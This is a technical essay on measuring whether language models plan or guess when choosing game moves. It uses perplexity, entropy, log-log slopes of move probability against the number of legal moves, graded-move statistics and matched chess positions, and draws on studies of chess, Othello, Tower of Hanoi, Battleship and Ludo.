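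Balogh and Jelasity measured each model's perplexity on unseen games of the kind it was trained on. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and is roughly the effective number of tokens over which a model spreads its probability. With ordinary training, perplexity was 5.76 for 10 million random games and 2.16 for 16 million human games. With the uniform target, it was 6.24 for the random games and 5.92 for the human games. Ordinary training on human games therefore produced much more concentrated probabilities. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such models predict good moves as well as legal ones, but a model could do that by copying what people usually play.

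### A language model compared with a random and a perfect player

Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) used it to compare language models with a random player and a perfect one. The puzzle is convenient because n, the number of legal moves, is three in every position except those with all the disks on one peg. Those positions have two legal moves, and the researchers left them out.

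Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 played through a program that carried out one move at a time, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Their distributions come from counts of how often each model made each move in each position, not from token probabilities. The random player gave each legal move a probability of one third. The perfect player always took the move that left the shortest route to the goal.

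As the number of disks grew, the models' success rates collapsed, and did so with fewer disks than when the models wrote out a whole solution at once. Their moves diverged further from both the perfect player's moves and random choice. They often went in loops, and with eight disks, about 40% of the time they repeated a sequence of moves they had already made from the same position. Su and colleagues conclude that the models were following fixed, high-probability patterns and succeeded only when the pattern happened to fit the puzzle.

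The loops are better evidence for this than the divergences. Moves that differ from both reference players rule out random play and perfect play, but a player that planned carefully towards the wrong peg would also differ from both. The counts are also small, because no trials were repeated. If a model visits a position only once, its observed distribution there assigns 100% to one move. The divergence from random choice is then 0.459, even if the model picked that move at random.

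The growth with the number of disks could also be partly an artefact. Su and colleagues restricted the perfect player to positions that the model had visited, but they do not mention doing the same for the random player. The number of possible positions triples with each added disk and reaches 6,561 with eight. If the random player's probability was spread over all of them, the random player would diverge more from the model on larger puzzles, regardless of how the model played.

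### Games in which random play is best

In some games, a flat distribution is the right strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any preference, so the safest strategy is to play each move with probability one third. A strategy that assigns probabilities to moves is called a mixed strategy, and a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own. A player who had worked out the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors could have the same probabilities as a player who had never thought about the game.

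*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tests whether current models find such strategies in a variant of matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match Column (Top with Left, Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. Foster set Row's prize for Top with Left at two, four or eight times a base amount. In equilibrium, Row still chooses Top exactly half the time, because Column's prizes have not changed and any other split would make one of Column's choices better than the other.

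The six models, which included Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did not play this way. With reasoning switched on and the prize at eight times the base, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time. One would expect this from a player that looks at its own prize and ignores how the opponent will respond to it. A model that thought further ahead would have had flatter probabilities here.

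With the prize at twice the base amount, the models chose Top about half the time because they almost always took the first action listed, not because they were mixing. Foster had written twelve versions of each prompt, varying the letters for the two actions and the order in which they were listed. Gemma 4 took the first action in all 1,440 of its replies, and the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. Gemma 4's effective number of moves was therefore 1 within each version, but 2 when pooled over all versions, the same as for a coin toss.

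Choices can also be evenly distributed overall but follow patterns over time. West and Potts asked Llama models for sequences of ten random numbers from 0 to 10. A truly random sequence of this kind most often contains three repeats. The base models came close to that, but the versions with further training most often produced none. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two small models for a series of independent random guesses at people's heights. They found that a model's internal activity statistically predicted numbers it had not yet written, increasingly well as the series went on. The evidence is limited because they used greedy decoding and fitted thousands of activation values to only 69 sequences per model. Still, asking a model for random output doesn't guarantee that it produces each item independently.

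Foster also gave the models a simpler task, with no opponent, in which the prompt stated the probability for each of two letters. Without a random number generator, none of the models reliably produced the stated probabilities, even when they could see their earlier choices. They came much closer with a generator.

A model may therefore identify random play as the right strategy and still be unable to play randomly. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested these two abilities separately with a racing game. Each player has seven horses of different speeds and enters one unused horse per round. The faster horse wins the round. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each round, a program suggested one of the model's horses at random, so the model could play randomly just by accepting the suggestions.

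Yang used the accepted and rejected suggestions to update the odds that a model was randomizing. With seven horses left, accepting a suggestion multiplied the odds by 4.6, and choosing another horse multiplied them by 0.4. The two weaker models, including GPT-4.1-mini, mostly rejected the suggestions regardless of the prompt. Stronger models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini followed the suggestions more often when the prompt said random play was an equilibrium.

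These models are now old, but the experiment shows how token probabilities can mislead. A model that accepts every suggestion gives the suggested horse a probability close to 100%, even though its play is completely random. The distribution is flat only when averaged over many suggestions. The same is true of a model that calls a random number generator before it answers.

### How further training narrows the spread

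West and Potts found that training base Llama models into assistants made them easier to beat at rock-paper-scissors. They saw the same effect in hide-and-seek, where the model picks one of seven hiding places and a program looks in the place the model was most likely to pick. The share of rounds in which the program finds the model therefore estimates the model's average top-move probability.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
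|---|---|---|
| Random choice, for comparison | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Base model | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| Tulu, trained on example answers | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| Tulu, trained on preferred answers | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| Tulu, full training | 77.6% | 66.8% |
| Meta's own instruction-tuned version | 56.5% | 69.0% |

The larger base model's top-move probability is 1.7 times chance (1/n), and that of Meta's instruction-tuned version is 4.8 times chance. The increase cannot come from better lookahead, since the ideal strategy is to hide at random and the models with more concentrated probabilities lost more often. Further training may well improve lookahead in other games, but higher confidence is not evidence that it has. If a chess-playing model strongly favours one move, experimenters should, where possible, run the same positions through its base version.

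The models' confidence also varied for reasons unrelated to the next move. In rock-paper-scissors, the versions with further training became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models showed no such consistent pattern.

Raising the temperature does not make a tuned model's random picks as even as the base model's. When West and Potts asked for a single random number from 0 to 10, Meta's smaller instruction-tuned model answered 7 most of the time. They then raised the temperature of the smaller tuned models until the entropy of the next token was at least as high as the base model's, but the numbers were still less evenly distributed. Much of the extra randomness went into replies that were not valid numbers.

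## What does the correlation between move probability and the number of legal moves show?

A random player gives each of n legal moves a probability of 1/n, which falls as n grows. Suppose a language model still gives its most probable move 57% when there are sixteen legal moves, about nine times the random figure. If its highest move probability stays far above 1/n across many positions, whatever the value of n, the model must be distinguishing between the moves in some way. This is the strongest argument for treating the correlation between move probability and n as evidence against guessing.

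The conclusion that the model does not choose moves at random is right, but it does not need a correlation. A single well-measured probability of 57% for one of sixteen moves is enough. A correlation could add information about how the model's preference changes as the number of legal moves increases. No published study appears to have reported this correlation for a language model, but it is easy to calculate for invented players.

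### Three invented players

All three play in positions with 2, 4, 8 and 16 legal moves. The guesser chooses at random. The memoriser repeats moves from its training games without evaluating them, and always gives the remembered move a probability of 90%.

The evaluator scores every move and plays each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, as in Chen and colleagues' formula. In every position, one move scores three points more than each of the others. A rival therefore has e^−3, or about 5%, of the best move's weight, and the best move's probability is

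p = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^−3).

| Player | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | Rank correlation | Log-log slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | −1 | −1 |
| Evaluator | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.57 | −1 | −0.24 |
| Memoriser | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | undefined | 0 |

A rank correlation depends only on order, so it equals −1 whenever probability falls with every increase in n, however slightly. It therefore cannot separate the guesser from the evaluator. The ordinary correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is even more misleading. Between p and n it is −0.84 for the guesser and −0.99 for the evaluator, so anyone who took a stronger negative correlation as a sign of guessing would mistake the evaluator for the guesser. The memoriser has no correlation because its probability never varies.

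The log-log slope is the slope of the best-fit line through log p plotted against log n. Doubling the number of legal moves halves the guesser's probability but cuts the evaluator's by only about 16%. The slope distinguishes all three players, so it is the better statistic to report.

The slope is still not a fixed property of a player. The evaluator's slope is −0.13 between two and four moves and −0.37 between eight and sixteen. Between 20 and 40 moves, a range common in chess, it would be −0.60. It approaches −1 as n grows, because the combined probability of the weak moves eventually exceeds that of the best move. The slope also changes with temperature. With the same scores and the same four values of n, it is −0.02 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.75 at a temperature of 3. Further training can also sharpen a model's probabilities without improving its lookahead, so a shallow slope may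 be a result of that training.

A simple ratio avoids part of this problem. It divides the favourite's probability by the average probability of its rivals:

R = p(n − 1) / (1 − p).

The guesser's ratio is always 1. The evaluator's is always about 20, so its preference stays the same and its probability falls only because there are more alternatives. The memoriser's ratio rises from 9 to 27, 63 and 135, because keeping a move at 90% takes a much stronger preference when there are fifteen alternatives than when there is one. The table doesn't show this increase, since it lists the memoriser's probability as 90% throughout.

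### Different methods, same slope

The memoriser does no planning but has the flattest slope of the three, so a probability that stays high as n grows is not evidence of planning.

The evaluator's formula uses the moves' scores, but not how the player calculated them. Its favourite move could lead by three points because the player followed the replies and found a forced win, or because it counted the captured pieces one move ahead. A pattern-based player that had seen one move twenty times as often as each of the others would produce the same probabilities. Lookahead and one-step evaluation favoured different squares in the tic-tac-toe example at the start, but the slope does not depend on which square the player favours.

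A planner can have the same slope as a guesser even when some moves are better than others, unlike in the six-mark version of tic-tac-toe, where every move is equally good. Suppose an evaluator looks ahead and finds half of the legal moves equally good and the other half three points worse. Each good move then has a probability of about 1.9/n: 95% with two legal moves, 48% with four, 24% with eight and 12% with sixteen. The slope is exactly −1, so only the height of the line distinguishes this player from a guesser.

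Even arbitrary preferences can produce a shallow slope. If a player drew its move probabilities at random for every position, with every possible set equally likely, its top move would have an average probability of 75% with two legal moves, 52% with four, 34% with eight and 21% with sixteen. The slope would be −0.61. Part of this apparent preference arises because the experimenter always selects the largest of n probabilities, where n is the number of legal moves. The experimenter can avoid this by measuring a move chosen without looking at the model's probabilities, such as the one a chess engine rates best. For the random player, that move's probability would average 1/n.

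### What else changes with the number of moves

In real games, n rarely changes on its own. The simplest complication is a forced move, where n = 1 and the only legal move has a renormalised probability of 1 whatever method the player uses. Adding one forced position to the memoriser's four would give it a rank correlation of −0.71 where it had none before, so forced moves should be counted separately.

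In tic-tac-toe, the number of legal moves is nine minus the number of marks on the board, so no statistical method can separate its effect from that of the move number. The amount of calculation also falls as the board fills, since eight empty squares can be filled in up to 40,320 orders and four in up to 24. A model that became less confident with more legal moves might be responding to the number of alternatives, the length of the remaining game or the emptiness of the board.

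Battleship has the same problem if the candidate set is the untried squares, since each shot removes one. Hornbeck's game against ChatGPT in *A Little Analysis Goes* shows how an unrelated event could then produce a correlation. After about thirty shots, Hornbeck suggested a change of strategy, and ChatGPT said it would sweep the board row by row. The next shot in a sweep is easy to predict, so ChatGPT probably gave those shots high probabilities. They came late in the game, when few untried squares were left. Hornbeck did not record any probabilities, but ChatGPT's confidence probably rose as n fell, partly because Hornbeck had suggested the change.

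Memorised openings link n to the stage of the game in a different way. Feldman and Bucchiarone note in *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) that early chess-playing versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, did best in openings, where there was more data. Suppose a chess model gives its move a probability of 90% in familiar openings with about 20 legal moves and 45% in middlegames with about 40, and that n doesn't affect its confidence within either stage. Pooling the two stages still gives a slope of −1, the same as the guesser's.

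Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, found a pattern of this kind in Othello, though they measured whether moves were legal, not how probable they were. They gave sequences of random legal moves to a small network trained on about 132,000 human games and had it continue them. Its next move was legal 95% of the time on average but 88% of the time after 15 moves, and the rate was below average for sequences of roughly 10 to 30 moves. The number of legal moves in Othello generally rises before it falls again, so the network was less accurate in a stretch of the game with more moves to choose from. Rohekar and colleagues suspect that memorised statistics help the network at the beginning, and they left early positions out of their main experiments. In Othello, unlike in tic-tac-toe, the same value of n can occur both early and late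 in the game, so it is possible to separate n from the move number.

Positions with more legal moves tend to have more good ones. Nagar and Tan's random-play baselines for tic-tac-toe imply that positions with at most two legal moves have an average of no more than about 1.5 best moves, while positions with five or more have an average of at least about two. A player that divides its probability among equally good moves will therefore look less confident as the number of legal moves grows.

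The score gap between the best and second-best moves may also shrink as the number of legal moves grows. If the evaluator's favourite leads by three points when there are four moves but by only one point when there are sixteen, its probability falls from 87% to 15%. The slope between the two cases is −1.25, steeper than the guesser's.

### The model may be choosing from a different set

All these calculations count every move the rules allow, but a model may not recognise all of them. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language and asked them to list every legal move in a position. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, produced exactly the right list 84% of the time across all the games but only 15% of the time in chess. In chess, the moves that appeared in both its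 list and the correct list averaged 78% of the moves that appeared in either. The other three models never got the whole chess list right.

Newer models may well do better, and a player can choose a good move without listing the rest. But if a model leaves out legal moves mainly when there are many of them, its slope will be too shallow. For example, a model might pick at random from all four legal moves in one position, but from only eight of the sixteen in another. Each move it picks from then has a probability of 25% in the first position and 12.5% in the second, which gives a slope of −0.5 even though the model has no preference among those moves. A shallow slope therefore rules out random choice among all legal moves, but not random choice within a smaller set.

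### Moves from the same game are not separate evidence

A single chess game can supply dozens of positions, but they aren't independent, because they share a history, an opponent and usually a conversation. A model that assigns unusually high probabilities to its moves early in a game may keep doing so. After making mistakes, it may also go on playing badly because it is continuing a text that contains them.

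Small differences in earlier text can affect later probabilities even while the generated text stays the same. In *Aside*, Hornbeck compared two runs of a small gpt-oss model that differed at the 61st token, where one had "variation" and the other "variant". The next 61 tokens were identical, but their probabilities had shifted slightly. At the 123rd token, the two most likely candidates, " a" and " instructions", swapped ranks, and the texts diverged again.

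Ignoring these links makes a result look more certain than it is. If each game supplies m positions and the errors within a game have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation says that the variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 games of 30 positions each and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 3.9, so the 1,500 positions provide about as much information as 385 independent ones. The loss is smaller for a slope when n varies as much within games as between them, but some loss usually remains. Using ten different prompts for the same position also does not produce ten independent positions.

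### The closest published work

Świechowski and colleagues come nearest to the proposed test. They described each game by 40 structural features and correlated these with how often a language model's answers were completely correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in games where the rules for updating the position were more deeply nested, with a correlation of −0.53. For the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of update rules correlated most strongly with performance, at −0.60.

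These correlations concern the accuracy of simulating a game, not the probability of a chosen move. The number of legal moves is not among the ten strongest that Świechowski and colleagues list. Each game is one data point, so there are only 35, and a game with complicated rules probably differs from a simple one in many other ways. Świechowski and colleagues suggest building families of games in which an experimenter can change one source of difficulty at a time.

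The test needs probabilities for game moves. Hornbeck's *Aside* gives probabilities for words in a conversation, and *A Little Analysis Goes* gives game moves without probabilities. Hornbeck announced the next post after *Aside*, the last in the series, as a reply to another blogger with corrections and answers, not as an experiment on game moves.

### Changing n while the stage stays the same

A sound experiment would vary the number of legal moves and keep as much else as possible the same. Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle Su and colleagues used, is unsuitable because the number of legal moves hardly varies. The 8-puzzle, the subject of *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, is better. It has eight numbered tiles on a 3×3 grid, which the player puts in order by sliding one at a time into the empty square. There are two legal moves when the empty square is in a corner, three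 when it is on an edge and four when it is in the centre, however long the game has lasted.

The puzzle is also small enough for a computer to calculate the shortest solution from every position. Each move makes the remaining solution one step shorter or longer. An experimenter can therefore choose positions that are equally far from the goal and have exactly one good move. After any other move, the remaining solution is always two steps longer than after the good one.

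Every slide moves the empty square from an edge to a corner or the centre, or back. If the solved puzzle has its empty square in a corner, all positions an even number of steps away have two or four legal moves, and all positions an odd number away have three. Comparisons at a fixed distance are therefore only possible between positions with two legal moves and positions with four. Random choice would give the good move a probability of 50% with two legal moves and 25% with four, while the evaluator from the table would give it 95% and 87%.

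A few hundred positions might be enough to distinguish the evaluator from the guesser. If the logarithm of the good move's probability varies between positions with a standard deviation of 1, 100 unrelated positions of each kind would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4 around the estimated slope. The evaluator's slope over this range is −0.13 and the guesser's is −1, so the experiment could separate them but could not measure the slope precisely.

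Another approach is to keep a single position and change the list of permitted moves. The experimenter could start with sixteen legal moves, then tell the model that only eight of them are allowed, then four, then two, keeping the best move on every list. The board, the move number and the lead of the best move would stay the same. The order of the list should change each time, because some models are more likely to choose moves from particular places in it.

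This design controls n very well, but it also exposes a limit of the whole method. If a model scores each move independently, shortening the list only rescales the probabilities. With sixteen moves listed, the evaluator gives its best move 57% and each of the others 2.85%. When the list is cut to eight moves, the best move's share is 0.57 / (0.57 + 7 × 0.0285), or 74%, as in the table. The whole curve follows from the probabilities in the original position, so measuring it cannot show how the model arrived at them. If the results differed from this calculation, that would show that the list itself had influenced the model.

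### A regression for positions from real games

Many experimenters will want to use positions from ordinary games, where they cannot hold everything fixed. They can estimate the separate effects with a regression:

log p = a + b log n + c·m + d·g + error.

Here p is the renormalised probability of the move that an engine rates best, m is the move number, and g is the gap between the engine's scores for the best and second-best moves. The coefficient b is the slope after controlling for m and g. A model that guessed uniformly at random among the legal moves would have b = −1 and zero for a, c and d.

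The data should include only positions with at least two legal moves and, for the main analysis, a single best move. Exact token probabilities are preferable to counts of repeated replies, particularly if the analysis also covers the model's most probable move, because the sampling error in that move's share of replies depends on the number of legal moves. A linear effect of move number would also fit Othello badly, because the number of legal moves and the network's difficulties both rose and then fell during the game. Separate constants for the opening, middlegame and endgame would be safer.

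The equation also needs the product of log n and g, because the effect of n depends on the gap. Over the four values in the table, the slope is −0.75 for an evaluator whose best move leads by one point and −0.04 for one whose best move leads by five. A single b would average these slopes, so its value would depend on which positions the experimenter chose. Standard errors should be grouped by game so that a long game does not count as dozens of independent observations, which requires at least a few dozen games.

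None of these controls rules out memorised patterns, since a model can have memorised good moves from any stage of the game. Renaming the parts of the game is a partial check. When Świechowski and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in their game descriptions with random strings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success at simulating five moves fell from 73% to 64%. With unrelated dictionary words, it fell to 52%. If a model still favoured good moves when the names were random strings, familiar wording would be a less likely explanation, but the gap between 64% and 52% shows that the choice of new names also affects performance.

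The coefficient d may be more useful than b. A positive d would mean that the model gives the best move more probability when the engine scores that move further above the alternatives. This is relevant to planning only if the gap in the engine's scores comes from later moves and differs from the gap a player would see by looking one move ahead.

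## Do the probabilities follow the consequences of the moves?

Entropy and the log-log slope would be the same if a model preferred the worst moves to the best. The next test is to grade every legal move, using an exact solver for a small game such as tic-tac-toe or an engine such as Stockfish for chess, and check whether better moves get more probability.

### Grading every legal move

Suppose a chess position has four legal moves, with these invented grades and probabilities:

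| Move | Chance of winning afterwards | Rank | Loss | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 65% | 2 | 5 | 12% |
| C | 40% | 3 | 30 | 30% |
| D | 10% | 4 | 60 | 8% |

A move's rank is its place in the engine's ordering from best to worst, and its loss is how many percentage points worse it is than the best move. Top-k agreement is the share of a player's moves that the engine ranks k or better. This model would play one of the engine's top two moves 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

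Ranks don't show how large a mistake is. B and C are next to each other in the ranking, but B loses 5 points and C loses 30. Multiplying each move's loss by its probability and adding the results gives the expected loss, which is 14.4 points for the model and 23.75 for a random player.

Another statistic, Kendall's tau, compares the two orderings pair by pair. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. The model's ordering matches the engine's on five of the six pairs and reverses one (B and C), so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

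### Does confidence go with quality?

In *LLMs for Game Theory*, Banfi and Gamage (2026) report the closest published measurement for a language model. They gave 500 randomly selected tic-tac-toe boards to LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, and asked for a move on each without written reasoning or examples. For each reply, they averaged the entropy of the token probabilities and compared it with the move's rank among the legal moves. The rank correlation between entropy and move quality was −0.471, so less certain replies tended to contain worse moves.

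Banfi and Gamage measured probabilities over all the tokens in the vocabulary rather than over the legal moves. The model wrote its moves as coordinates in brackets, so uncertainty about either the format or the square would raise the entropy. As they point out, entropy can also be high early in the game because several moves are equally good.

A player that never looks ahead could produce the same correlation. One-step evaluation is confident and correct when a player can complete a line of three, but when the danger is several moves away, its scores may be close together and its choice wrong.

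Separately from the correlation, the same paper describes a prompting method that raised the model's average result from −11.6% to +9.5% over 100 games against an imperfect opponent, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. When entropy was high, the method gave the model more examples of similar boards with their best moves and had it write out more lines of reasoning. Queries per game rose from 3 to 48. Even a fixed number of solved examples, with no written reasoning, improved the result to −5.2%. The gains show that the extra help worked, but they are not evidence that the model's original probabilities followed the consequences of its moves.

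Lucca's experiments with a new strategy game are less encouraging about confidence. Lucca pre-registered the benchmark, writing down the questions and expected answers before the test games. The small language models lost to random play, which contradicted one of those expectations. The main results are wins and losses, and Lucca did not grade individual moves.

The benchmark also included two "decision models", which return a probability for every option on a list instead of writing text. Each always played its top option. Bespoke Labs' Nimble won 102 of its 150 games, and Google's gemini-decision-1 won 51 against the same opponents. Nimble was less confident despite winning more. It gave its chosen action a probability of 15.6% on average, about 2.7 times what it would be under random choice, while gemini-decision-1 gave its choice 21.8%, about 3.5 times the random probability. Both models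 were also less confident in the games they won than in those they lost.

Lucca made these comparisons after the fact and suspects that differences between opponents explain the gap between wins and losses. The number of legal actions may also contribute, because a winning player usually has more units to move and so divides its probability among more options. Separating these explanations would require grading individual positions.

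### Graded moves without probabilities

Most game benchmarks record only the moves the model played. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models play Connect Four against a perfect solver and chess against Stockfish at its lowest level. They graded the Connect Four moves with the solver and the chess moves with Stockfish at level 20. The table gives the share of moves that ranked in the top three. The random figures assume seven legal moves in Connect Four and 30 in chess, which is about average.

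| Player | Connect Four | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, approximate | 43% | 10% |
| o1 | 83.1% | 45.9% |
| o3-mini | 74.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% | 25.4% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that accuracy drops sharply in chess, but part of the drop comes from the larger number of legal moves. o1 was 1.9 times as likely as a random player to choose a top-three move in Connect Four, and 4.6 times as likely in chess. It still achieved only about 40% of the possible improvement over chance in chess, compared with about 70% in Connect Four, so chess was harder for it, though by less than the raw figures suggest. In the weakest result, an older Llama model played half its chess moves outside the top ten, but a random player with 30 legal moves would do so two thirds of the time.

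Every model lost every game of Connect Four to the solver, even those that chose a top-three move more than 80% of the time. Over 15 moves, o1 would choose a move outside the top three two or three times, and a single bad mistake can lose the game. The expected loss would have measured how serious these mistakes were.

These models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and newer models have since overtaken them. A separate result for o1 is relevant to using n as a measure of difficulty. Across ten kinds of planning puzzle, o1's accuracy had a stronger negative correlation with the total number of state-action combinations than with the average number of legal actions per step. Larger puzzles may require more lookahead, but they may also just give the model more chances to make a mistake.

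*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* studies a version of Battleship in which, on each turn, a "Captain" either fires at a hidden ship or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner who can see the whole board. Asking a question is useful only if it improves later shots.

In the earlier Battleship example, the three-square ship on a five-by-five board had 12 possible positions, and the best shot had a 33% chance of a hit. Asking whether the ship lies horizontally would leave six positions whatever the answer, and the best next shot would then have a 50% chance. The study's decision rule multiplies this later chance by a discount between 0 and 1 and recommends asking the question if the result is greater than 33%, which here requires a discount above about 0.67.

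The researchers collected 126 games from 42 people, tested language models in both roles, and compared the models' questions, answers and shots. A separate program, not the language models, calculated the hit probabilities by sampling possible boards. Llama 4 Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82% when this program chose among the model's suggested questions, selected its shots and decided when to ask. Someone who saw only the moves might credit the language model with much better planning, but the program did the added lookahead.

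### Strong chess without search

A player can choose excellent moves without looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to grade about 15 billion chess moves, with 50 milliseconds of search per move. They then trained a network of the same general type as a language model to predict the grade from the position and the move. During a game, a program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. This is one-step evaluation, because the program never generates the opponent's reply.

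In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, many of which required a sequence of correct moves. AlphaZero, which searches, solved 95.6% when it simulated 400 continuations before each move and 56.1% when it used only its move probabilities. We could not tell from the scores of 95.4% and 95.6% that only one of the two players searched.

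Memorised positions cannot explain the result, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But the network had a weakness consistent with playing without a plan. When several moves were winning, their scores were almost identical, and the network could start one winning line, switch to another and end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them had a winning chance above 99%, so the rating of 2895 includes a little help from search.

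They also trained a small version that outputs move probabilities directly, as a language model does when choosing a move. Its most probable move matched Stockfish's in 56.7% of positions, but Kendall's tau across all legal moves was only 0.116. Its training data gave the best move in each position but not the order of the rest. A version of the same size trained on grades for every move reached 63.0% and a tau of 0.259. A language model trained on the games of good players may have the same problem, so a low correlation between probability and quality across all moves does not mean that its most probable moves are bad. Expected loss is more informative because it gives little weight to the order of moves the model would almost never play.

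Later work has brought lookahead back in different forms. Hamara, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, combined a learned representation of chess positions with a narrow search six half-moves deep (three moves by each player), and estimated its rating at 2593. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) instead trained the network to look ahead without a separate search program.

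### Search during training and search during play

A defender of planning could reply that the chess network absorbed the results of search during training. Every grade it learned came from Stockfish's search, and Ruoss and colleagues describe their network as containing an approximation of that search. The link is even more direct in Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela is trained to make its move probabilities match how often a search visited each move. Those probabilities summarise past searches even when Leela plays without searching.

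This reply explains why the moves are good, but absorbing the results of past searches is different from searching the current position. A search program generates continuations from the current position, so it can find consequences unlike any in earlier positions, and it usually plays better with more time. A network that has absorbed search results recognises features that went with good outcomes in training, and it uses the same amount of computation for each evaluation. Some of that computation could be a form of lookahead, but only experiments on the network's internals could show this.

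The difference matters if planning is defined as making a choice that would change if its later consequences changed. In ordinary chess, a network that absorbed the results of search during training can meet this definition. If a small change to the position makes a sacrifice fail, a well-trained network may lower the move's score without calculating why. To show that the network isn't calculating, an experimenter has to change the consequences in a way that training did not cover.

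### Pairs of positions

The first step is to separate lookahead from one-step evaluation. This requires positions that look the same one move ahead but lead to different results later, including some where the most tempting move is a mistake.

*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) comes close to this design. It uses 480 hand-built positions from Ludo, a race game in which players move up to four pieces by rolling a die. Each position poses one choice, such as capturing an opponent's piece or bringing one's own piece home. The study compared the moves of six language models with those of a program that searched two moves ahead. It did not record the models' probabilities. The models agreed with the program 40% to 46% of the time, which may not be far above chance, since random play would agree at least 25% of the time and more often when fewer than four pieces can move. The program is also an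 imperfect standard, as it won only 59% of its games against a one-step player.

DeepSeek-Chat's agreement with the search program depended on the type of position. When the model could either capture or bring a piece home, it always captured, and the program never did. In another category, where the model's habit matched the program's choice, they agreed 88% of the time. A test with only positions of the second kind would have made a fixed habit look like good planning. Jain and Kumar also presented identical boards with either a neutral history or a story about a grudge, and the grudge changed some of the models' choices even though the consequences of the moves were the same.

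A small chess ending shows how a matched pair would work. Capital letters are White's pieces, K and k are kings, P and p are pawns, and White is to move:

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . k . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  P . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . p
1  . . . . . . . K
   a b c d e f g h
```

White has three legal moves. The king can capture the pawn on h2 or move to g2, or White can push the a-pawn, which becomes a queen if it reaches the eighth rank. The second position is identical except that Black's king is one square to the right, on f6.

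If White pushes the pawn at once, it reaches a8 on White's fourth move, and Black's king has three moves in the meantime. From e6, the king gets to b7 and can capture the new queen. From f6, it gets only as far as the c-file, which is too far away. If White starts with either king move, Black gains one extra move and catches the pawn from both squares. So all three moves lead to a draw when Black's king starts on e6. When it starts on f6, the push wins and the two king moves draw.

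A simple one-step player counts pawns. After the capture White is one pawn ahead, and after either of the other moves the count is equal. Let the lookahead player count a win as 1 and a draw as 0, and let both players turn scores into probabilities with Chen and colleagues' exponential formula. The step to g2 gets whatever the other two moves leave over:

| Account | Capture, king on e6 | Push, king on e6 | Capture, king on f6 | Push, king on f6 |
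|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Pattern-based choice | depends on training | depends on training | probably similar | probably similar |
| One-step evaluation | 57.6% | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Lookahead | 33.3% | 33.3% | 21.2% | 57.6% |

With Black's king on f6, the one-step player and the lookahead player give their top moves the same probability and have the same entropy, but one favours the capture and the other favours the push.

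The most useful measurement is the change between the two positions in the logarithm of the push's probability divided by the capture's. For the one-step player, this logarithm is −1 in both positions, so the change is 0. For the lookahead player, the logarithm rises from 0 to 1. A player that gives later consequences a weight of γ, as in Chen and colleagues' formula, has a change of exactly γ. A different temperature would rescale the change, so its exact size matters less than whether it is reliably above zero. Both positions share the same prompt, move notation and value of n, so most of the problems that affect a correlation across different positions cancel out.

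The experiment also needs a comparison change that leaves the outcomes the same. Moving Black's king from e6 to d6 alters the description of the board as much as moving it to f6, but all three moves still draw. If a model simply gave pawn pushes more probability the farther away the enemy king was, its probabilities would shift both from d6 to e6 and from e6 to f6, whereas lookahead predicts a change only between e6 and f6. The experiment would also need many pairs of positions, with different pieces and with the board mirrored so that the pawn runs up the other side.

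### New rules as a control for memory

Chess players have a shortcut for this kind of ending. They imagine a square whose side runs from the pawn to the eighth rank, and if the enemy king can step into the square in time, it catches the pawn. The shortcut appears in beginners' books, so a model could have learned to tell e6 from f6 without counting moves. Its probabilities would then match the lookahead row of the table.

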